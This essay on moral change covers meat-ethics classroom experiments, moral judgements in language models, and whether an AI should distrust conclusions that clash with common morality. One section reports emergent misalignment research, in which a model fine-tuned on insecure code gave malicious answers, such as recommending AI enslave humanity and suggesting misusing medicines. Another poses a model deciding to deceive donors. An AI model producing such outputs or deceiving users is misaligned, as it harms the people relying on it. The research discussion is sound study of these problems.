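Most people decide what to eat several times a day, so eating meat is a more ordinary case than pushing a man off a bridge. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether an argument could change both students' verdict on eating meat and what they bought. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

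The researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms. These students then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with footage from such farms. The other group read and discussed Singer's argument that people should give money to charity instead of spending it on luxuries. About a week later, all the students received an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained some students' receipts from campus restaurants.

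In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment, but this time they had all the students study meat ethics and compared their purchases with those of students who were not in the classes.

| | 2020 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students included after absences | 1,143 | 730 |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43%, compared with 29% of the charity group | 54%, up from 37% at the start of term |
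| Students with usable receipts | 495 in both groups | 113, plus 226 for comparison |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before and after the lesson | 52% and 45% | 51% and 42% |
| The same for students who did not study meat | 52% and 52% | 52% and 53% |

In 2020, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.35 standard deviations. If we pick one student from each group at random, the one who studied meat has about a 60% chance of condemning it more strongly.

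In 2020, all the teaching assistants who taught the lessons on meat were vegetarians, so students might have been copying them. In 2023, most assistants ate meat, and their students cut back by about as much as the 2020 students had. The researchers also showed the video to only half the students in 2023, and it made no detectable difference to their opinions. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw the video and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, though the second drop was barely significant because there were so few receipts.

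Singer's argument about luxuries was less successful. Students who had studied it were no more likely than students who had studied meat to call spending on luxuries unethical, and their intention to avoid such spending was 0.25 standard deviations weaker. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

### Opinions and purchases

Opinions and purchases both changed, but the link between them was weak. In 2020, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and the share of a student's purchases that contained it was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation. In 2023, 35% of the larger purchases by students who agreed that eating such meat is unethical contained meat, compared with 50% for the other students. Only one student in 2020 clearly seemed to have become vegetarian after the lesson. Most of the drop in meat purchases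 came from many students buying a little less meat.

In 2020, Schwitzgebel and colleagues also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and 10% of the users in each group chose a meal without meat. The evidence for an effect on purchases therefore comes from the receipts, which came from a minority of students.

Other researchers have found similar or smaller effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in ten economics classes at Occidental College, where some students had a lesson on meat, health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases, then gradually rose again over the year. But an extended analysis, covering three years and more than 100,000 meals, showed a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

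*Educational Interventions and Animal Consumption*, by Feltz, Caton and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment with 267 students and a comparison of 208 others in college classes with or without animal ethics. The students in the laboratory read philosophy papers or a pamphlet, or watched a video about farming or one about making coffee. They rated statements such as "It is normal to eat meat" before and after. On a seven-point scale, average agreement rose from 4.3 to 5.0 among those who watched the coffee video, perhaps because the questions had made them defensive. It rose less, to 4.6, among those who read Rachels. In the college classes, agreement fell from 4.1 to 3.7 among students who studied animal ethics. Neither study detected a change in how much meat students said they ate.

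Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found that even very large shifts in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. By contrast, *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports on 102 British students given a free dinner for watching a video. About 20% of those who watched one about the environment or ethics chose a plant-based meal, and none of the others did, but this was a single meal.

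*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* pools 41 randomized studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. On the measure used above, a random person from the treated group would have about a 52% chance of eating less meat than one from the control group. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the analysis for guessing at some effect sizes and leaving out small studies, so the exact figure is doubtful. Still, most attempts to reduce meat consumption achieve little, and the lessons at Riverside did unusually well.

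### Which arguments persuade whom

Rachels appeals to something most students already believe, that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong. Jansson and Strimling tested more generally whether arguments work best when they appeal to values people already hold. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, 375 Americans reported their values and their opinions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read short arguments for a position on each issue, some about care and fairness and others about loyalty, authority or respect for tradition.

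Arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while the other arguments persuaded only conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* adds that people's values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of which arguments would persuade them. For example, appeals to tradition should rarely persuade a Republican who cares little about it.

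This supports one assumption of the theory of opinion change in the previous section, but people outside a laboratory choose whom to listen to and also hear the other side.

### Asking the same people again

Judging whether an experiment has changed someone's mind requires knowing how much answers vary without one. Psychologists asked 607 students at Ohio State University what they thought of alcohol and how far their attitude reflected their core moral beliefs. Two months later, 454 of them answered again. Among students who saw their attitude as strongly moral, a one-point difference in the first answer predicted a 0.83-point difference in the second, compared with 0.67 points among those who saw it as less moral.

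Five such studies, covering 19 topics and delays of two days to two months, found the same tendency overall, though its strength varied by topic. In the study on alcohol, the tendency was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as how certain people were and how important the topic was to them.

People may hold on to moral attitudes because they experience them as facts about the world, or because they attach strong emotions to them. People with moral attitudes are also more likely to resist group pressure. But in one set of experiments, people with strongly moral attitudes were harder to persuade with practical arguments and no harder to persuade with moral ones. Someone who supports the death penalty as a matter of justice, for instance, may not care what it costs but may worry about executing the innocent.

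This fits what Horne and colleagues found, since the surgeon case confronted people with one of their own moral judgements. However, when researchers asked people the same moral questions repeatedly, some answers changed in ways that new reasons could not easily explain. Other experiments found that reasons and evidence can change moral views, mainly by making people rely less on their intuitions. Thinking harder tended to make people more confident in the view they already had.

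### What gives way

People seem to protect whichever they hold more firmly, the verdict or the principle. Nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, so they weaken a principle that few had thought through. Students were already divided about eating meat, and some changed their verdict after encountering an argument against eating it. This supports moral correspondence for verdicts that are ordinary in the sense that people agree on them. Eating meat is ordinary mainly in the sense that it is common, and being common did much less to protect the verdict, though it may have protected the habit.

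None of these experiments tested a conflict between a firm principle and an equally firm verdict, measuring both before and after. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not ask whether students who rejected Rachels's conclusion also rejected his principle about suffering, or only doubted that it applied to what they ate. Feltz and colleagues came closer by asking whether human interests should always come before those of animals. A week after the laboratory experiment, students who had read Rachels or the pamphlet agreed with this less than those who had watched the coffee video. So some students may have changed a general attitude along with their verdict.

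It is also hard to extrapolate from changes over weeks to changes over generations. At Riverside, condemnation of factory-farmed meat rose by 17 points within about six weeks, whereas Americans' acceptance of gay relations took 21 years to rise by 31 points. If classroom changes lasted and added up, societies would change their verdicts much faster than they do. Probably many of these changes fade, or people hear arguments for the opposite view.

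Experiments can also underestimate change. The students at Riverside heard one argument and then went back to restaurants where about half of the larger purchases contained meat. Over decades, laws, prices and other people's habits can change too, and each makes a new verdict easier to live by. Much of the change between generations comes from young people who never held the old verdict, which no experiment on adults can reproduce. For example, a child whose family rarely eats meat may come to condemn eating it without having to change her mind.

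## How language models carry moral judgements over to new cases

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also form moral verdicts from examples, and researchers can control those examples far more closely than a person's upbringing. They can ask a model thousands of questions, then retrain a copy to see which answers change. The results also matter in practice because people ask models for advice about situations that no developer foresaw.

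### Where a model's verdicts come from

Training begins with a huge collection of text. The model reads the start of a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the word that came next becomes slightly more probable. People usually write about theft and cruelty with disapproval, so a model that predicts their writing well also reproduces the disapproval, even though nobody writes moral rules into it at this stage.

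In a second stage, called fine-tuning, developers turn the model into an assistant. They may train it on sample answers, or ask people which of two answers is better and train it to produce more of the preferred kind. Many companies also write down principles for their models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, explain that these principles shape the feedback a model gets in training, much of which comes from other models.

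Developers can then check the model's verdicts on familiar cases, but a good score doesn't show what the model has learned. Suppose one model has learned that lying usually harms people, and another that any mention of lying calls for disapproval. Both will condemn a man who lies to his wife about money, but only the second will condemn a family who lied to the police to protect refugees in the attic. Likewise, the theories of pleasure and satisfied wants discussed earlier fitted every familiar act equally well.

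### Clear cases and contested ones

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 1,367 situations, each with two possible actions. In 687 clear cases, one action is plainly better, as when a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run her over. In 680 contested cases, neither is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Because a model's answer can depend on the wording, the researchers put every question in six forms and repeated each form five or ten times. They estimated how likely each model was to pick each action.

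Most models usually picked the common-sense action in the clear cases and were close to undecided in the contested ones. But in some clear cases, often involving sports or games, at least seven models strongly favoured the wrong action, such as taking a short cut in a marathon. And seven of the models had definite preferences in most contested cases, choosing the same action about 80% of the time on average.

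Four of those seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also tended to agree with one another. Across the contested cases, the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.75, while their correlation with any model in a second, mostly open-source group was at most 0.28. If each action is equally likely to be the favourite, a correlation of 0.75 means that two models favour the same action in roughly 77% to 88% of cases, and 0.28 means roughly 59% to 64%. The lower figures assume that the models' scores follow bell curves, and the higher ones assume that a model always gives the same answer to a given question. All four models strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die.

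Scherrer and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the four models agree because their developers trained them on people's preferences between answers. If they are right, training that mostly concerned ordinary requests also led the models to give firm answers to questions that divide people, such as doctor-assisted suicide, on which Americans are almost evenly split.

The agreement on clear cases is partly due to how the researchers selected them. Three people judged each of these situations, and the researchers dropped any that the majority found ambiguous. Like Robinson and Kurzban's core of wrongs, the clear cases are clear because people agree about them. The result shows that models can reproduce such verdicts, but it doesn't show how many everyday situations are this easy. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found a very similar contrast using the same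 situations. Many models were almost perfect on the clear cases, but their answers on the contested ones were much less consistent when the form of the question changed.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues deliberately looked for disagreement between models. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values, which makes the request harder to handle. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

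Of 300,000 such requests, more than 220,000 (73%) produced a significant disagreement between at least two of the twelve models. This figure can make disagreement seem more widespread than it is, because twelve models form 66 pairs and a single pair is enough. Answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests (23%), which is a better guide. Neither figure shows how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers built the requests to be difficult.

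The disagreements partly followed company lines. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. But models from the same company also disagreed. OpenAI trains its models to follow a single published document, yet when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the document, and any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. A hard request may have several acceptable answers, so disagreement does not prove that a model is wrong. But these results show that models can share the familiar verdicts, and even the written principles, and still disagree on harder cases.

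Which cases count as clear also depends on who is asked. For example, a model that calls homosexuality acceptable preserves the ordinary verdict in Sweden but reverses the one in Nigeria. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international opinion surveys and found that the models rated most topics as more acceptable than respondents did, with less variation across cultures. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models matched local views in many countries, while the ratings of some large Llama models (made by Meta) were unrelated to local views or even contrary to them.

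### When narrow training spreads

The disagreements so far are mostly about hard cases, as moral correspondence would predict. But experiments show that narrow training can also change a model's verdicts on easy cases.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. The examples did not discuss ethics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity. In one answer to a user who mentioned being bored, it suggested misusing medicines.

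Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The flawed code alone did not cause it, because when users in a control experiment asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model's answers to other questions stayed normal. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user, and applied it to all kinds of conversations.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why the damage from narrow training is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. Activations recorded before the training could help predict how badly the model would answer particular questions afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for unrelated questions in much the same directions as those for the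 training examples. The researchers tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that had learned the narrow task as well with less damage elsewhere.

These results count against the expectation that errors will stay at the margins. Newton's formula is reliable for a bullet because a bullet travels far below the speed of light. A remark about boredom is similarly far from insecure code, yet training on insecure code still made the model's answer worse. The spread of errors apparently depends on how similar two cases are inside the model, which may not match what a person would call similar. The predictions from activations are a first step towards measuring that similarity, but they cover only one model after one kind of training, and they cannot show whether its verdict is right.

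The danger is easy to exaggerate. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful examples, and even on the selected questions about 80% of the answers were not misaligned. The damage is also easy to reverse, since researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model's behaviour. But developers can only repair a change they notice. If they test a model only on the task they trained it for, they may miss a change in how it answers other questions, such as those from a bored teenager.

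Narrow training can also change a model in ways that are merely strange. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

### Models of past centuries

Other researchers have deliberately tried to produce models that reflect past moral views. If a model takes its morality from its training text, models trained on text from different centuries might show how much moral views have changed. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a smaller and a larger model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using books, laws, newspapers and speeches dated between 1221 and 2022.

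They tested the models with 5,104 questions, some from the contested half of Scherrer and colleagues' survey and others from questionnaires about values and worldviews. The answers gave each model a score on 19 dimensions:

- ten moral rules, such as not killing and not deceiving
- five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity
- four worldviews: traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated

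Qiu and colleagues compared centuries by calculating the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 when two centuries' scores are in the same proportions. Similarity on the moral foundations was high between every pair of centuries, while similarity on worldviews generally fell as the gap in time grew. The researchers suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history.

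That would support moral correspondence, but the models could hardly have shown anything else. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of modern writing, and trained it further on each century's texts. A second modern model had cleaned those texts and put archaic passages into modern English. The modern influence is obvious in the answers. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent, and they later trained a second set to do better.

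The choice of questions also favours similarity. The researchers removed any question that depended on knowledge of a particular period, which leaves little room for practices that later generations abandoned. The similarity measure adds to the problem, because lists of positive numbers tend to look alike. Suppose two models had these scores, which show how often each gives weight to a foundation:

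| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The models have opposite priorities, but their cosine similarity is 0.90. Like the rank correlations between ancient laws and present-day judgements, cosine similarity can be high even when the moral difference is large.

### Models that have read only old text

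A better test needs a model that has never been trained on modern writing. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that instructing a modern model to pretend cannot fully remove what it has learned about later events. Their own Ranke-4B models are trained only on texts written before a fixed date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 imitated the prose of the period much better than a far more capable modern model.

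Modern text is hard to exclude. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Language Model from 1913* that the modern outlook can return during fine-tuning, because the sample answers normally come from living people or modern models. They therefore fine-tuned their own model, TypewriterLM, only on answers built from the words of documents written before 1913. They also report that Talkie, a larger model whose training text is supposed to end in 1930, can name the American president of 1936.

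Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, turned 12 questions from long-running opinion polls into unfinished sentences, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", for the language model Talkie to complete with a moral verdict and a reason. They sampled many completions and gave priority to the position that came up most often. In Talkie's completions, the death penalty was justifiable because murder is so dreadful, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

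Few Americans would now endorse the verdict on interracial marriage, but about half still accept the death penalty. Neither these answers nor the surveys can show what share of verdicts has survived, because pollsters wrote the questions. The researchers also warn that the model's answers do not establish what people of the time believed.

The experiment mainly tested how Talkie would affect people today. The researchers had 121 people guess Talkie's verdicts and talk with it, while 119 others did the same with a modern model. Before and after, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. So people may tend to imagine past morality as closer to their own ideals than the writing of the time suggests.

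*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents several language models trained only on Polish text written before 1918, and these also reproduce prejudices. When the researchers entered a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Another imitated a population study, with invented statistics. However, the phrase was likely to elicit such text, and a neutral opening produced a birth notice, so these few samples don't show how often the prejudice appears without such a prompt.

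All such models learn from the writing of people who were published. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters Talkie invents are mostly well-off, literate people, such as physicians and journalists, and that the printed record left out many women's voices. What counts as ordinary in such a model therefore reflects the people who published. Most of the models also represent too late a period to show the old verdict on slavery while it still prevailed, since Britain and the United States had abolished slavery well before 1913. A model of American opinion in 1800 would need text from before then, and much less of that survives.

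### Slavery in two centuries of books

Researchers can study the earlier period with a simpler method that doesn't require a conversational model. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced the moral associations of English words in each decade from 1800 to 1999. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space where words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. For each decade, they averaged the positions of words known to express virtue, and did the same for vice. They then measured how far a word such as "slavery" lay from each average.

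To turn the distances into probabilities, the method gives each class a weight of e^(−distance) and divides it by the total weight. If a word lies 1.0 from virtue and 1.2 from vice, the probability that it belongs with virtue is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%. If it later lies 1.2 from virtue and 0.8 from vice, the probability falls to 40%. To check the method, the researchers left out one known word at a time and had the program classify it. For the 1990s, it correctly sorted 90% of the words into virtue or vice, compared with 50% for guessing.

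"Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice in the early nineteenth century and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the time of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue. The large change for "slavery" fits the history of abolition and is of a kind that ProgressGym's general questions could not detect.

But the words that appear near a term are only indirect evidence of how people judged the thing it names, because the method can't separate changes in how words are used from changes in moral views. The associations of "gay" changed largely because the word took on a new meaning. Xie and colleagues also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest shifts, and "humiliation" was among those that moved most towards vice, probably partly because an older religious sense, in which people humbled themselves before God, declined. Defenders of slavery often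 wrote of "servitude" or the South's "peculiar institution", so "slavery" may have been more common in the writing of its opponents.

### Unintended extension and faithful copying

A model that learns from present-day judgements can extend them in ways nobody intended, as when training on bad code led a model to give bad advice. It can also accurately copy judgements that are mistaken.

If a model accurately copied a society's mistaken moral verdicts, testing it against those verdicts would not reveal the mistake. A philosopher in a slave society would have the same problem if he checked his theory against the verdicts of the day. A model trained on the verdicts of South Carolina's free citizens in 1850 might condemn theft, approve the sale of a child away from her mother, and agree with the citizens on every case its developers had held back for testing. The Polish models are a real but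 crude version of this, because their makers regard the prejudice in the output as evidence that the training worked.

Developers can help keep a model from extending moral judgements in unintended ways by tying it closely to the verdicts people now give in many different situations, but it will then copy people's mistakes more closely too. If it reasons from general principles instead, it might correct a mistake or reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model has learned that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor pleasure, and also that buying factory-farmed meat is acceptable. If it applies the principle and condemns the purchase, its developers could call this an error of generalization, while Norcross would say that the conclusion is correct and that most people overlook it. Comparing the model's verdicts with present opinion cannot settle whether the developers or Norcross would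 be right.

Models may also make present mistakes harder to correct. Qiu and colleagues worry about a loop in which models learn people's values, repeat them to millions of users, and then learn again from what those users say. They cite evidence that conversations with opinionated models change people's views. They propose training models to anticipate moral change, and first tested this with their historical models. In one task, a model received the preferences of successive centuries and scored up to 45 points for closely matching later ones. Some methods only followed each century's preferences, while others tried to continue the trend.

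The results depended on how the researchers trained the models. With one common technique, following scored 31.7 and the best attempt to continue the trend scored 31.3. With another, following scored 23.3 and the best attempt to continue the trend scored 29.5. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The task also provides little evidence about real moral change, because the models for all the centuries began as the same modern model.

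The researchers recognise that a forecast based on trends in answers to existing questions cannot supply a concept that nobody has yet formed. Opinion surveys up to 1970, for example, would not have included a question about sexual harassment, which did not yet have a name. And even if a model could predict what people will think in a century, their verdicts might be worse than ours.

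## Whether an AI should distrust conclusions that clash with common morality

A language model can reason its way to a moral conclusion that almost everyone rejects. Suppose a model writing charity appeals concludes that inventing a starving child would raise more money and so save more lives. Each step may look valid, but most people would still say that lying to donors is wrong. Moral correspondence can serve as a check in such cases, with the reasoner treating a conflict with a widely shared verdict as a sign of error. People can use this check too, but it matters more for an AI system because one model may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations.

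### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully do so. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". But it should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong, for example if a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal. It should also answer plainly when a question has only one reasonable answer, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Neutrality is only the default, so a developer can, for example, instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action.

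The rules about acting on moral conclusions are stricter, and neither users nor developers can override them. The assistant must not pursue goals of its own, which rules out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", for instance by whistleblowing. It should never try to benefit humanity directly unless someone explicitly instructs it to. OpenAI monitors for violations automatically but leaves decisions about reporting users to people. After human review, it may refer a case to the police if someone is in imminent danger.

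A user's moral argument should not change how the assistant interprets these rules. If a user insists that thousands of people will die unless the assistant breaks one, the assistant should generally refuse to debate the point. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the guidance on moral questions in either revision, although both revisions included small edits that the notes do not describe.

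These rules restrict what an assistant says and does, whatever it has concluded. A model that found Norcross's argument against factory farming convincing should still provide a recipe for roast chicken. If the user asked whether eating the chicken was wrong, it should describe the main views. The correspondence check goes further, because it concerns what the model should believe.

OpenAI's reason for neutrality is that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But someone has to decide which questions are open, and their answer depends on when they live. A company writing such rules in South Carolina in 1850 probably would not have listed slavery among the obvious wrongs.

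### How often a convincing argument is sound

The case for the check is that bad arguments for surprising conclusions probably far outnumber good ones. Suppose a reasoner reads 1,000 arguments against widely shared verdicts, and 20 of them are sound, meaning their premises are true and their conclusions follow. The reasoner accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 10% of the unsound ones. It therefore accepts 18 sound arguments and 98 unsound ones, so only about 16% of the arguments it accepts are sound.

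If p is the share of all the arguments that are sound, s the share of sound ones the reasoner accepts and u the share of unsound ones it accepts, then the share of accepted arguments that are sound is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

| Arguments that are sound (p) | Sound ones accepted (s) | Unsound ones accepted (u) | Accepted arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 17% |
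| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

The reasoner already accepts most sound arguments, so it would gain little by getting better at recognising them and a great deal by getting better at spotting unsound ones. The reasoner in the first row would have to cut its acceptance of unsound arguments from 10% to about 1.8% before even half of the arguments that convinced it were sound.

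All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To count the sound arguments, a researcher would already have to know which shared verdicts are mistaken. Williams's argument that present-day societies are probably making catastrophic mistakes does not settle the matter either, because a society could be badly wrong about five practices while people produced thousands of bad arguments against its other beliefs.

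The share of sound arguments also depends on who supplies them. Philosophers usually publish an argument after colleagues have tried to refute it. Some chatbot users want help with something harmful and will try any argument that might work, so even 0.2% may be too high an estimate for their arguments. This is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that users cannot argue the assistant out of its most basic restrictions.

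The calculation slightly overstates the case for common verdicts, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If 16% of the accepted arguments against common verdicts are sound, at least 16% of those verdicts are mistaken.

A second opinion can help a lot. Suppose another reasoner, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, examines the 116 accepted arguments. It will accept about 16 of the 18 sound ones and 10 of the 98 unsound ones, so about 62% of the arguments both accept are sound. A second copy of the same model would help much less, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

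### The same check in a slave society

A reasoner in South Carolina in 1850 that used this check would have concluded that the argument for abolition was probably wrong, with a 16% chance of being sound on the numbers above. It could not have told from the calculation that this was one of the 18 good arguments rather than one of the 98 bad ones.

This objection is serious, but a 16% chance that an argument is sound is not a reason to ignore it. If the reasoner rejects all 116 arguments that convinced it, it avoids 98 mistakes and misses 18 truths. Rejecting them all is better only if missing a sound argument is, on average, less than about 5.4 times as bad as accepting an unsound one. A planter who wrongly accepts the argument for abolition gives up some profit, while one who wrongly rejects it keeps people enslaved. So even at 16% he should stop buying slaves. The check would have protected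 slavery only if people had ignored every argument it marked as probably mistaken.

Taking the stakes into account creates a different problem, because anyone can make up enormous stakes, as the user does when he says that thousands will die. A reasoner who always gave in would resemble the fanatic in Barrett's examples, who gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. A reasoner can instead give more weight to harms it can verify. Anyone could see the suffering of enslaved people, but the reasoner has only the user's word for the deaths he threatens.

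A reasoner could also expect more mistakes in some verdicts than in others. Huemer recommends distrusting intuitions that favour the people who have them, and slave-owners profited from the verdict that slavery was permissible. If 20% of arguments against self-serving verdicts were sound, then 69% of those that convinced the reasoner would be sound. But a clever reasoner can find self-interest behind almost any verdict. For example, someone who wants to break a promise could say that the duty to keep promises serves the interests of creditors.

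### Karnofsky's search for future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks people should be more suspicious of common morality itself. In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky (2022) writes that ethics based on common sense seems to have "a horrible track record". He quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who points out that people once thought a father had a duty to beat his wife and children, and that homosexuality was once a hanging offence. Karnofsky wants to make decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress than those conventional wisdom recommends now.

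Karnofsky proposes deriving verdicts from a few carefully examined principles instead of judging each case by intuition. One principle is to count every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. Another is to give benefits and harms consistent weights, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. These principles support familiar verdicts, such as that we should not seriously harm one person to give another a minor benefit. They also imply that reducing the suffering on factory farms could matter more than many causes people find more compelling. He worries that his discomfort with such conclusions is mostly just "avoiding weirdness", whereas under the correspondence check the same discomfort is evidence of a mistake.

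Karnofsky compares his approach to physics. People can guess fairly well how a rock will fall into water, but the law of gravitation gives much more reliable predictions in unfamiliar situations. Physicists could test that law by measurement, however, and nobody can test a strange implication of Karnofsky's principles that way. One such implication, raised by a commenter on *Future-proof ethics*, is that if small benefits always add up, it could be right to let someone be electrocuted rather than interrupt a show that a very large crowd is enjoying.

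The best evidence for the proposal is the record of people who reasoned this way. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, supported the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. But another commenter points to James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge who attacked Mill's defence of women's rights, and wonders whether the best-known utilitarians are famous partly because their ideas won. If so, their record makes the method look more reliable than it is.

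### Are later views better?

Several commenters also asked why anyone should care what later generations will think. A Christian from 1400 would probably see the present as an age of moral decline, and people today might be equally appalled by the future. *Whither Moral Progress?* poses the underlying challenge of showing that moral change has a direction and is not a random walk.

Even random changes in moral views would look like progress to the people who came last. Suppose a society has views on 100 yes-or-no moral questions and reverses ten of them at random every century. People today would disagree with people from three centuries ago on about 24 questions, from two centuries ago on 18, and from one century ago on 10. The numbers grow by less than ten per century because some reversals undo earlier ones. To people today, the society would seem to have moved steadily towards the right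 answers, while someone from three centuries ago would see a steady decline.

Real moral change is not entirely random. One commenter notes that people stopped believing in witches because they knew more, and that societies have tended to extend rights to more people. Another replies that people have also stopped giving moral weight to ancestors and ghosts. That change may also reflect better knowledge, but it weakens the claim that moral concern simply keeps expanding.

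In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers that by progress he means only changes the reader would regard as improvements, for example because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. He never meant to defer to whatever people happen to believe later. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more. He compares this to taste in art, which he regards as subjective but thinks a person can improve.

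This reply deals with the objection about deferring to the future. If a totalitarian regime were about to take over the world permanently, for instance, Karnofsky's view would give nobody a reason to adopt the regime's morals now. But the reply also makes the proposal less useful as a test. To work out which conclusions will look good after moral progress, an AI must first decide which changes would be progress, using only its present judgement. Narrower questions would work better, such as whether a verdict depends on a factual mistake or whether the people it affects would accept the reasons for it.

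### Three ways to soften the check

Developers could keep some of the check's protection and still leave room for moral change. They could tell a model to do one of the following:

- revise its beliefs but keep to conventional conduct
- apply the check only to conclusions that permit what people now condemn
- raise new conclusions for people to discuss

To see how these rules differ, imagine two assistants. One works for a planter in South Carolina in 1850 and concludes that slavery is wrong. The other works for a merchant in Florence in 1400 and concludes that charging modest interest is permissible. Assume both are right.

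| Rule | Slavery: the new view forbids | Interest: the new view permits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to conventional conduct | Goes on drafting bills of sale for slaves | Refuses to draft loans at interest |
| Check only new permissions | Acts on its conclusion | Distrusts its conclusion |
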